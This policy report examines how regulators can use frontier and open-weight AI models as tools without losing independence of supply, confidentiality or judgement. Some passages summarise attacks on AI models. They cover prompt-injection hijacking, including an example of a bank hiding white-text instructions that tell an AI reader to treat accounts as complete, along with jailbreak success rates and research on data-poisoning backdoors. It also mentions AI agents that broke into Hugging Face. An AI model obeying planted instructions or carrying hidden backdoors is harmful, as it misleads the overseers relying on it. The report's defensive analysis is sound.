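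Several of these agencies are regulators. The Federal Housing Finance Agency oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Reuters reported that its director announced that the agency and both companies would stop using Claude. The regulator and the companies lost the same tool, so neither gained an advantage. The Treasury, whose bureaus include the IRS and a bank supervisor, also stopped using Claude. Its spokesman said in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* that about 100 engineers had been using Anthropic's products for coding and had switched easily to tools from OpenAI and Google.

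One FDA employee expected more trouble, complaining in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no substitute for serious scientific work and that the change would wipe out 18 months of effort, including a year spent training reviewers to write prompts. This was one anonymous person's forecast, and the FDA's release of a more powerful Elsa two months later suggests it was too gloomy. But even when a replacement is available, some of what staff learned about working with the old model is useless with the new one.

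The courts were slow to resolve the dispute. In late August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, according to MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind the government's actions "slim". By then six months had passed, and the FDA had long since moved to Gemini.

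In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing certain national-security work. Anthropic disagrees with the ruling. But if a customer can reasonably worry that a developer will alter its model, an overseer investigating that developer has more reason than most to worry.

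### What a downloaded copy protects against

AISI points out that a provider can't change or withdraw an open-weight model once it is in use. Neither of the government's actions against Anthropic would have removed such a model from an agency's computer. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) similarly notes that restrictions imposed after a release may fail if the model is open. This protection matters most to overseers outside the US, which have no say in American export controls or in disputes between an American company and the Pentagon.

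A fixed copy is also useful as evidence. Suppose a tax authority's model flags a return in 2026 and the case reaches court in 2029. If the authority kept the weights and settings, an expert for either side can run the same model on the same return. A rented model may no longer be available by then. Anthropic retires old models because the cost of serving models rises with the number served. It has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but that doesn't oblige it to run an old model for a customer's court case.

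An overseer that has a model's weights may still not be allowed to use them. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If the ban had gone ahead, American agencies would have had to comply, even with the weights still on their disks.

An overseer can get much of this protection without open weights by using more than one supplier. The State Department had built its internal chatbot on several models, and a source told FedScoop that the order against Anthropic had vindicated that approach. Two closed suppliers are probably enough for an agency that can work without AI, as almost all of the authorities in Prenio's survey could. But if both suppliers are American, a broader export-control order could cut off a foreign supervisor from both models on the same day.

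### Who can read an overseer's questions?

Anthropic's terms for its strongest models illustrate what a provider can see. Since 9 June 2026, it has kept all questions to these models and all their answers for at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this applies on every platform, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company says it needs the records because some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one question, hoping one will get past the safeguards.

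By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that a small group of approved reviewers may read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, and that a log the reviewers can't alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

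Some customers had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing except the results of its automated safety checks. They could keep those terms only with older models. An agency whose rules forbade storage therefore had to accept a weaker model even if it stayed with Anthropic's closed models.

Banks and other regulated firms objected to the new policy, and Anthropic designed an alternative with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the records stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans them and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic consulted a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, as well as the audit firm KPMG. Anthropic mentions public-sector customers but names no bank supervisor. The system was due to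 reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, some customers could use the new models without having their records stored, under an arrangement Anthropic may withdraw.

| Arrangement | Where the questions are stored | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | With Anthropic, for 30 days | Approved reviewers, mainly after an automated warning |
| Claude through Amazon or Google | In that company's cloud, for 30 days | Approved reviewers, mainly after an automated warning |
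| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account | The customer's staff, though Anthropic's software scans everything |
| Open weights on the overseer's machines | On the overseer's premises | The overseer's staff |

Most of these arrangements are probably good enough for a bank supervisor, which mainly needs to keep its suspicions from the bank, because the bank can't see Anthropic's records. They are much worse for an overseer of Anthropic itself, which has more reason to hide its questions from Anthropic and is more likely to have them read by Anthropic's staff. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, for example, an evaluator has to ask it for that help, and automated systems flag that kind of request for a person to read.

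### What government contracts can promise

In June 2026 GSA proposed a standard clause for federal contracts in which a language model handles government data. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the clause would forbid suppliers to train on the data, sell it or use it to guide their own business. It would also require "eyes off" handling, meaning that none of the supplier's staff could read the data the system processes. These duties would apply to the model's developer and every company between it and the agency.

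The clause would also require a supplier to give 30 days' notice before replacing or discontinuing a model, and to let the agency try the successor alongside the old one. The supplier would have seven days to report a change that made answers less accurate, and could not let the model refuse work because of the company's own discretionary policies. The limit on refusals would help an agency whose analysis ran into a developer's filters, as METR's did at OpenAI.

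GSA (2026) published the clause to gather comments before deciding what to do, so it was not yet binding. Its exemption for models built into common commercial products, such as word processors, leaves a large gap because overseers often get their AI in that form. Notice periods also would not protect overseers from another part of the government. Anthropic could not have given 30 days' warning of an order that took effect at once.

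Private hosting keeps an agency's questions from reaching the model's developer, whereas a contract only restricts what a supplier may do with them. CAISI took this precaution with GLM-5.2 by not using Z.ai's own service. Open weights don't protect an authority that types the same questions into a Chinese developer's public website. Even a privately hosted model can still reveal what an overseer is investigating if it is allowed to search the web, because the search company sees the queries.

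### Do different models make different mistakes?

An overseer that checks a bank's AI with another developer's model is hoping that the two models fail on different cases. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure how far this is true. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance from models of that accuracy:

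similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of four-choice questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of the questions and they would pick the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so they would agree on about 81.3%. Their similarity is 0 if they agree only that often and 1 if they always agree, so if they agree on 90% of the questions, it is about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every answer.

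Goel and colleagues then had nine open-weight models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. In a separate test with twelve pairs of models, they trained the stronger model in each pair on labels from the weaker one. The stronger model gained more when the two differed more, presumably because each had learned things the other hadn't.

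They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reached the same conclusion after comparing more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four choices, unrelated mistakes would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the most accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different developers.

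This sets ability against independence. In an invented example, a bank's model sorts 1,000 loans into safe and risky and gets 100 wrong. The supervisor can choose between two checkers:

| | Weaker, unrelated checker | Stronger, similar checker |
|---|---|---|
| Loans it gets wrong | 200 | 100 |
| Bank's errors it repeats | 20 | 60 |
| Bank's errors it exposes | 80 | 40 |
| Correct answers it disputes | 180 | 40 |

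The weaker checker catches twice as many of the bank's errors, even though it makes twice as many itself, but it also raises far more false alarms. Real models are rarely as unrelated as the first column assumes, and Kohli's results suggest that using a model from a different developer removes only part of the overlap in errors. To find out which column is closer to its own situation, an overseer could run its tool and the bank's on old cases with known outcomes and count the errors they share.

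### Do models favour their own work?

Judgement is also less independent if a model is lenient towards text that it or a related model wrote. A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared the scores of nine AI judges with human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers more generously than the human ratings justified. They also favoured answers from other models by the same developer. Not every judge showed these biases, and the models tested are old.

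GPT-5.6 Sol's sympathy for the OpenAI agents that METR investigated may be a more recent example. But METR did not have a different developer's model read the same transcripts, so the sympathy may have had another cause, such as a general tendency to accept the account it is given.

Closed models can provide this kind of distance too. A supervisor whose banks use Claude could avoid Anthropic's models by renting Gemini, just as it could by running Kimi. Open weights help most when the overseer doesn't want to rely on any frontier developer, as when the AI Office investigates several of them at once. They provide no such distance if the overseen firm has downloaded the same model.

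### When an open model has learned from a closed one

Developers often train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. This is cheap because the other model can produce many answers already in the desired form. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for this purpose.

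A model trained this way learns to predict what its teacher would write, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher's summaries of loan contracts routinely omit one kind of guarantee, a student that imitates them well will omit it too. A supervisor that then compares the bank's closed model with its own open one would see two models from different countries agree, and might wrongly take that as confirmation.

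Distillation can also bias one model in favour of another. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on the answers of three larger ones, then used the larger models as judges. Each judge tended to favour the student trained on its own answers. An overseer using a distilled model would reverse these roles, with the student judging its teacher, but it would be reasonable to expect some of the same bias.

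A model trained on another model's output does not necessarily pick up all of its traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before. The preference passed to the student when both models came from the same starting model, but generally not when they came from different ones. Kimi and DeepSeek have their own starting models, so they are more likely to pick up Claude's visible habits than its hidden ones.

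An overseer usually can't find out how much an open model learned from other models. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full description of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. An overseer that downloads the weights can run the model, but the weights don't include a record of where the model's opinions came from.

### How safe are Chinese models for this work?

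The best open-weight models are Chinese. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese. The best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese ones.

In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to be hijacked by instructions hidden in material they read. When testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many of the Chinese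 Communist Party's inaccurate or misleading narratives as the American models did.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to seek confirmation elsewhere, but not to dismiss the measurements.

Hijacking is the most serious of these problems for an overseer, because the firms it oversees write most of what its tool reads. A bank could use white text on a white page to tell any AI reader to treat the accounts as complete. If the overseer's model is open, the bank can test the wording on its own copy first.

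Newer Chinese models may be harder to hijack. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When it used software that kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open models but less time than the closed American ones. An overseer can reduce the danger further by converting documents to plain text and by not letting the model that reads them send messages or change files.

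Weak safeguards against misuse matter much less, because safeguards exist to stop a model's user from doing harm, and here the user is the overseer. Weak safeguards may even be an advantage. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to attack software, so an evaluator who needed that kind of help would not have to ask a developer to switch off its filters.

Political bias is unlikely to affect a model's analysis of most loan files, but it can appear in unexpected places. The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write insecure code when the request mentioned a subject sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not test for political bias. A supervisor planning to use such a model to examine exposure to Chinese state banks or compliance with sanctions would need to run its own test, perhaps by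 changing only the names and countries in a set of files and comparing the answers.

American agencies may have few open-weight models to choose from. The first draft of GSA's contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required American AI. Under the less strict June version, contractors must, as much as possible, use systems whose core model does not come from a company controlled by an adversary government. The Professional Services Council (2026), which represents government contractors, objected that the clause's duties for developers of open-weight models were unworkable. The developer of a freely downloadable model may have no contract with anyone in the supply chain, so it is hard to see how a contractor could hold it to those duties.

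### Hidden behaviour

A model can also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Someone can plant one by adding suitable examples to the training data. The model then behaves normally in tests, because the tests don't contain the trigger.

A large amount of clean data does not seem to reliably cancel the effect of a small amount of poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in a model of 600 million parameters, and that a model of 13 billion needed no more, although it had been trained on far more clean text. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that poisoned examples that did little on their own could create a backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting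 ones. The second study used small models, so the effect may differ in large ones.

There is no public evidence that a leading open-weight developer has planted a backdoor, and a closed model could contain one too. An overseer is at greater risk if it trains the model further on its own files. The firms it oversees wrote many of those files, so a firm could in principle plant examples in its filings to influence what the model learns. This would be a slow and uncertain way to cheat, but the overseer would find it hard to notice.

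Copies can be tampered with too. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, the site that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. An overseer should compare its copy with a digital fingerprint that the developer publishes separately.

### What the hardware costs

The leading open-weight models of 2026 have between about 750 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. To run a model, a computer has to hold all of them in fast memory, and 750 billion parameters take up 750 gigabytes when stored in 8 bits each. CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai seems to use for its own customers, and reproduced results that Z.ai had published.

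The table gives a rough estimate of the cost of renting enough Nvidia processors for a year. It assumes $4 an hour for an H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, and $7 for the newer B300, which has 288. Prices vary a good deal with the supplier and contract length.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Processors | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 billion parameters, 8-bit | 750 GB | 8 H200 | $280,000 |
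| 2.8 trillion parameters, 4-bit | 1,400 GB | 8 B300 | $490,000 |
| 2.8 trillion parameters, 8-bit | 2,800 GB | 16 B300 | $980,000 |

The processors have more memory than the model itself takes up because it also needs room for the documents it is processing. Three engineers at $200,000 each would add $600,000, bringing the total to about $0.9 million to $1.6 million a year, not counting spare machines. The ECB or HMRC could easily afford that, but it would be a large expense for a small regulator or a non-profit evaluator.

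Renting a closed model is cheaper for most agencies. In AISI's long attack simulations, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. At that rate, an agency would have to use about a trillion tokens a year before the smallest of these systems paid for itself. A thousand officials who each used a million tokens every working day would use less than a quarter of that. The single server might not be able to process that trillion, which would take 33,000 tokens a second around the clock.

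Self-hosting also leaves an overseer dependent on whoever supplies the machines. If it rents them from Amazon or Microsoft, the cloud company can end the contract, though the overseer can then move the weights to another company, which it couldn't do with Claude. If it buys the machines, it needs Nvidia's chips, and the US government controls their export. The chips it already has would keep working, so a restriction would affect it only when it needed to expand or replace its equipment.

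### Will there be a next model?

Overseers have no guarantee that developers will keep releasing open weights. Developers publish weights to attract users and build a reputation, and may stop when they would earn more by charging for access. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and did not publish another language model's weights until August 2025. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are widely used, kept Qwen3-Max closed. Governments could also intervene. The US government has already considered a ban, and the Chinese government might decide that the country's best models are too valuable to give away.

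Mozilla notes that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. With several developers competing, overseers would still have a successor to use if one series ended. The danger is that the best developers all stop releasing weights at about the same time, perhaps because their models have become good enough at cyberattacks to alarm their governments.

If that happened, an overseer would keep its copy, but the copy would stop improving. Starting from the average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, and with the frontier rising 14 points a year, the copy would be 22 points behind after one year and 36 after two. The overseer would then have to rent a closed model on whatever terms were available, without the alternative that had given it some bargaining power.

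## How could overseers combine capable tools with independence?

No single arrangement gives an overseer a frontier model together with independence of supply, confidentiality and independence of judgement. An overseer of ordinary firms can come close by renting a frontier model for work that isn't secret and keeping an open-weight model in-house for work that is. An overseer of AI developers needs more help from the law, since its best tools come from the companies it investigates. The laws adopted so far mostly give overseers access to models so they can study them, rather than use them as tools in their own work.

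### A right to the same model

A law could require any developer that supplies a model to a bank to offer it to the bank's supervisor on the same day, at the same price and with the same usage limits. The Fed would then have had Mythos as soon as JPMorgan did. The US and the UK have no such rule, and the EU has only parts of one. For an overseer of developers, the equivalent would be a right to use whatever the developer's own staff use.

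According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the developer is complying with the AI Act if the information the office already has is insufficient. A developer that refuses access faces a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the practical details, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the regulation's entry into force to 10 August 2026.

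Under this regulation, the Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also specify how fast the model must run and make the developer switch off any logging of the Commission's activity, so on paper its evaluators get the same access as employees, with more privacy. But the access has to suit the objectives of an evaluation. The AI Office could run a developer's model to find out what it can do, but presumably couldn't keep it to read other companies' safety reports.

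The same regulation may make it awkward for outside experts to use frontier tools. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with any other AI developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Read literally, this requirement covers an ordinary subscription to Claude or Gemini, and METR's free use of OpenAI's models would certainly count. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert.

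In the US, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on developers' cooperation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models, and rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. A clause on the use of AI directs the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA, to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". That might have helped the Fed defend its own systems, but the order creates no enforceable rights, and the clause doesn't cover reading a bank's accounts.

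The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The threshold at which the order covers a model is classified. In September, Axios found that people in the industry still didn't know how companies should approach the government or who would review their models.

Britain has less law than either. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for legislation, did not include the frontier AI bill many had expected, according to Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. AISI tests models before release because developers let it, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In November a parliamentary committee named the lack of legal powers over model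 access as one of ten gaps in Britain's rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) noted that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation gives it no guarantees.

The government has proposed a narrower power in an October amendment to its cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it more modestly, as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen, with regulations and consultation to follow. Under either description, the power would let officials study AI systems but would not give bank supervisors a new tool.

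Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, opposes a law requiring independent testing. He argued on the BBC on 6 December that Britain might lose access to overseas technology if it regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). This is a serious objection for a country with few frontier developers of its own. It seems weaker against a law giving supervisors a right to use frontier AI, because a developer required to sell to a supervisor gains a customer, whereas mandatory testing may bring delay and bad publicity. But neither law would protect a British supervisor from an American export-control order.

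Developers also worry about security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of giving outsiders access, including theft of the model and stolen login details. Google supported the project, which covered private evaluators but not government regulators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies can manage such risks with temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and records of everything an evaluator does. Those records would show the company what the evaluator suspects, which is why the EU can have logging switched off. A third party could keep the records instead and open them only after a leak.

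### A head start

An overseer that gets a new model on the same day as the banks it oversees still has to learn what the model can do. With earlier access, it could test the model on old cases with known outcomes before any bank uses it, and find out which violations the model can detect or help hide.

The American order provides for some government agencies to get a covered model up to 30 days before its developer releases it to "other trusted partners". If the order had applied to Mythos and Anthropic had taken part, those agencies could have had the model a month before JPMorgan. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The order does not guarantee that the agencies chosen would include a bank supervisor.

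Thirty days would be generous by current standards. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The longest access period in their classification is more than 20 working days, about a month, which gives evaluators time to design their own tests and repeat those that go wrong.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a partial precedent in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. The wait delays one internal use, and it would give an overseer a head start only if the overseer could use the model during those two weeks.

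The US framework may restrict developers too. Axios reported that during the 30-day review the models would stay in high-security environments and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) interpreted "employees" as the developer's own staff, although the wording is ambiguous. Even if that interpretation is right, a developer might already have used earlier versions for months, because officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release.

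It is also hard to say when an internal model is new. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers can keep adjusting the systems they use internally without a formal release, and that regulators cannot independently find out which systems exist. An overseer's head start over banks is much easier to enforce, since the models banks rent have release dates. But the delay can make banks less safe. Banks with Mythos used it to look for holes in their own systems, and waiting a month would have left those holes open longer.

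### Frontier models on government computers

A developer can also install a closed model on machines it cannot access. Nobody can switch the copy off remotely, and the government's questions stay on those machines.

Governments already use commercial AI models on isolated networks. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on one for American intelligence agencies. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories, and the machine later moved to a classified network. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on a customer's premises with no connection to Google, and Singaporean government agencies were among its early customers. None of these systems was built for a bank supervisor or an overseer of AI developers.

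Security largely explains which institutions get their own copies of frontier models. A thief who copies a model's weights can keep them permanently, so a developer has reason to trust a nuclear laboratory with a copy before an insurance regulator. A government could address this by running one secure site for all its regulators. The real weakness of this arrangement is that each regulator would depend on the government that ran the site. For example, President Trump's order to stop using Claude applied to federal agencies wherever the model ran, so they could not have used even a copy on a government site.

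The copy also becomes outdated, and the developer decides whether to supply a newer one. The developer may delay the new version if the overseer has just fined it. The developer can't see the overseer's questions, but it trained the model that answers them, so this arrangement does little for the AI Office's independence of judgement when it investigates that developer.

### A rival's model

The AI Office could be more independent if it used Gemini to investigate OpenAI and Claude to investigate Google. The company under investigation couldn't withdraw or adjust the tool, and the tool would be less likely to favour that company's models.

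In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and Anthropic used automated auditors built on Claude for some of its tests. The exercise showed that one developer's model can help test another's, but it was not independent oversight, because the two companies had agreed to it and chose their own tests.

This arrangement is harder when the evidence is secret. In an investigation like METR's, the rival's model would have to run on a sealed machine whose contents neither company could read. That would require either both companies' consent or a law that made their consent unnecessary.

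A rival developer's model would still make many of the same errors, and it might also be biased in the industry's favor. Developers compete for customers, but they could all benefit if regulators accepted weak safety tests, and a model trained to treat its own developer's tests as adequate might judge other developers' tests just as leniently. An overseer could check for this bias by planting the same flaws in several developers' safety reports and comparing which ones each model found.

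### Splitting the work

An overseer can run open-weight models for routine and secret work and rent a frontier model for its hardest cases. It can start without a new law or special permission from any developer, and if it loses access to the rented model, it can fall back on the open-weight ones.

How it passes cases from one model to the other matters a great deal. In the earlier example of 10,000 filings, of which 100 were bad, the weaker tool flagged 60 bad filings and 495 honest ones. Suppose the agency sends only those 555 to the stronger tool, which recognises 80% of bad filings and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If the two tools' errors are unrelated, the stronger tool confirms 48 of the 60 bad filings and keeps 10 of the 495 false alarms:

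| | Bad filings found | Hours of review | Hours per bad filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker tool alone | 60 | 2,220 | 37 |
| Stronger tool alone | 80 | 1,112 | 14 |
| Weaker tool, then stronger tool | 48 | 232 | 5 |

The combination saves a lot of staff time but finds fewer violations than either tool alone, because it catches a bad filing only if both tools flag it. Real models share errors, so the stronger tool would probably confirm more of the 60 bad filings that the weaker tool flagged and clear fewer of the false alarms. Either way, it never checks the 40 bad filings that the weaker tool passed. An overseer that wants to find more violations should choose some cases for the frontier model by other means, such as the sums involved, tips from staff or a random draw.

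This arrangement is least useful when the hardest case is also the most secret. If the AI Office suspects that a developer has concealed a dangerous ability, it may need a frontier model to find the evidence but be unable to tell any frontier developer what it is looking for. Removing names from a question helps when the subject is accounting, but it helps less here because few companies are frontier developers.

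The supply of new open models may also shrink. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, and publishing a model's weights is irreversible. If those safeguards delayed the most capable open models, overseers who rely on such models would have to wait longer for them.

### Evidence the overseer can check

A law can also reduce the need for a strong tool by requiring firms to supply evidence that a modest one can check. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain doesn't require developers to provide safety evidence before they release a model. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government has promised to support AI verification, the new field of checking claims about how developers build and test their systems, with details to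 come in the following months.

Existing American laws require much weaker evidence. California and New York require quarterly summaries of how developers use their own models internally. Kwon and Casper note that regulators in both states get confidential summaries of the risks without the underlying test data, and cannot independently verify them. A summary is fluent prose written by the company being overseen, which is about the hardest kind of evidence for a weak tool to check.

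A stricter law would specify the records required. For example, it could require a bank to compute a digital fingerprint of its AI agents' logs every evening and send it to the supervisor. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the logs but would change if anyone altered them. If, six months later, the supervisor asks for the logs of 3 March, it can compute their fingerprint again and compare it with the one the bank sent. Free software can do this in seconds. The comparison would expose later editing, but it can't show that the logs were accurate when the agents wrote them, so the supervisor would also have to check them against the stock exchange's records.

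This approach protects all three kinds of independence because the overseer doesn't need anyone else's model. The firms bear most of the cost, which can be high, as it was for the Consolidated Audit Trail. The main danger is that the overseer will check what it receives and miss what it never thought to request, as the FAA did with Boeing's simulator test.

### No use that the overseer cannot follow

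A more drastic law would forbid a firm from using AI for a given purpose until its overseer could follow what the AI was doing. The firm would then bear the burden of making its systems easy to inspect, and would have a strong reason to do so.

It would take a test to establish whether the supervisor can "follow" the system. A neutral party could plant 100 faults, such as an order meant to mislead other traders, in the records of a bank's trading agents, and the bank could expand the system once the supervisor found enough of them. If the supervisor found 80, its true detection rate for such faults would probably be between 71% and 87%. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, but nobody knows in advance what a new system's real faults will look like.

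Some overseers can already stop a use, but not just because they can't understand the model. The European Commission, for example, can temporarily keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the law. Britain has no general power to halt a model's deployment, which is another of the committee's ten gaps. The closest precedent is supervisors' approval of banks' risk models, but the German banks that understated their risks show that requiring supervisors to approve a model doesn't guarantee that they understand it.

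Such a bar would let an overseer's weakness hold back everyone else. An underfunded agency could block a useful system for years because it had never bought the tools to examine it, and the pressure to approve would grow each year. A limit on scale would be less harmful, and it would still limit the damage from an undetected fault. For example, the bank could let its agents risk up to $50 million until the supervisor passed the test, and more afterward.

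### Small public versions of closed models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring every frontier developer to publish a small "analog" of each closed model, with a similar design and 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The developer would train the analog on the same data and then on the large model's answers, and release its weights one to three months after the large model is deployed. Anyone could then look inside the analog, test it and try ways to make it safer.

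The proposal depends on whether findings carry over from a small model to a large one. The paper, by researchers at the company Martian, cites an experiment in which researchers disabled a planted backdoor in a model of 0.5 billion parameters using a steering vector, a set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal calculations. After they translated the vector for models of 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the share of triggers that worked fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. Other researchers moved steering vectors from models of 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one of 8 billion.

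These results are promising, but the largest open-weight models of 2026 are about 350 times bigger than that 8-billion-parameter model. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that a frontier model may behave in ways that its small counterpart never does. These behaviours are often the ones that matter most to an overseer. If only the large model can carry out a 32-step cyberattack, or recognise that it is being tested, finding no problems in the analog is weak evidence that the large model is safe. A developer could also train an analog that was unusually well behaved.

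The paper estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including three years of hosting. Analogs of the biggest models would have to be larger than that to meet the proposed minimum. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need an analog with between 14 billion and 140 billion. If the cost rose in proportion to size, that analog would cost roughly $160,000 to $1.6 million, which is still little for a frontier developer.

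An analog would be little use for reading accounts or contracts, because it would be far weaker than the best open-weight models and would have learned from the closed model it might have to check. Its value is for study, especially by evaluators and academics who get no access to the large model.

### How the designs compare

The costs in this table are rough, and "no gain" means no better than renting the same model in the ordinary way.

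| Design | Capability gained | Independence of supply | Confidentiality | Independence of judgement | Cost | Whose consent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to the same model | Equal to the firm's | Firm and supplier can't refuse, but a government can | No gain unless the law also limits logging | No gain | Normal rental price | Legislators | Developers withhold the model from the whole country |
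| Head start | The same model, up to a month earlier | No gain | No gain | No gain | Staff for rapid testing, and delay for firms | Developers or legislators | Nobody knows when an internal model is new |
| Frontier model on government computers | Near the frontier at first | High until the copy ages | High | No gain | Likely over $1 million a year, plus strong security | Developer | The next version never comes |
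| Rival's model | Near the frontier | Safe from the overseen firm only | Good, but the rival may see the questions | Some | Normal rental price | The rival, and the firm if its secrets are involved | Both models have the same blind spot |
| Open weights plus a rented model | Frontier model for cases that aren't secret | High, with a weaker fallback | High for secret work | Some, if the models differ | About $0.9 million a year, plus rent | None beyond normal terms | The hardest case is also secret |
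| Checkable evidence | None, but checking gets easier | High | High | High | Mostly borne by firms | Legislators | The firm leaves something out |
| Bar on uses the overseer can't follow | None, but firms simplify their systems | High | High | High | Loss of useful systems | Legislators | The overseer gives in, or blocks too much |
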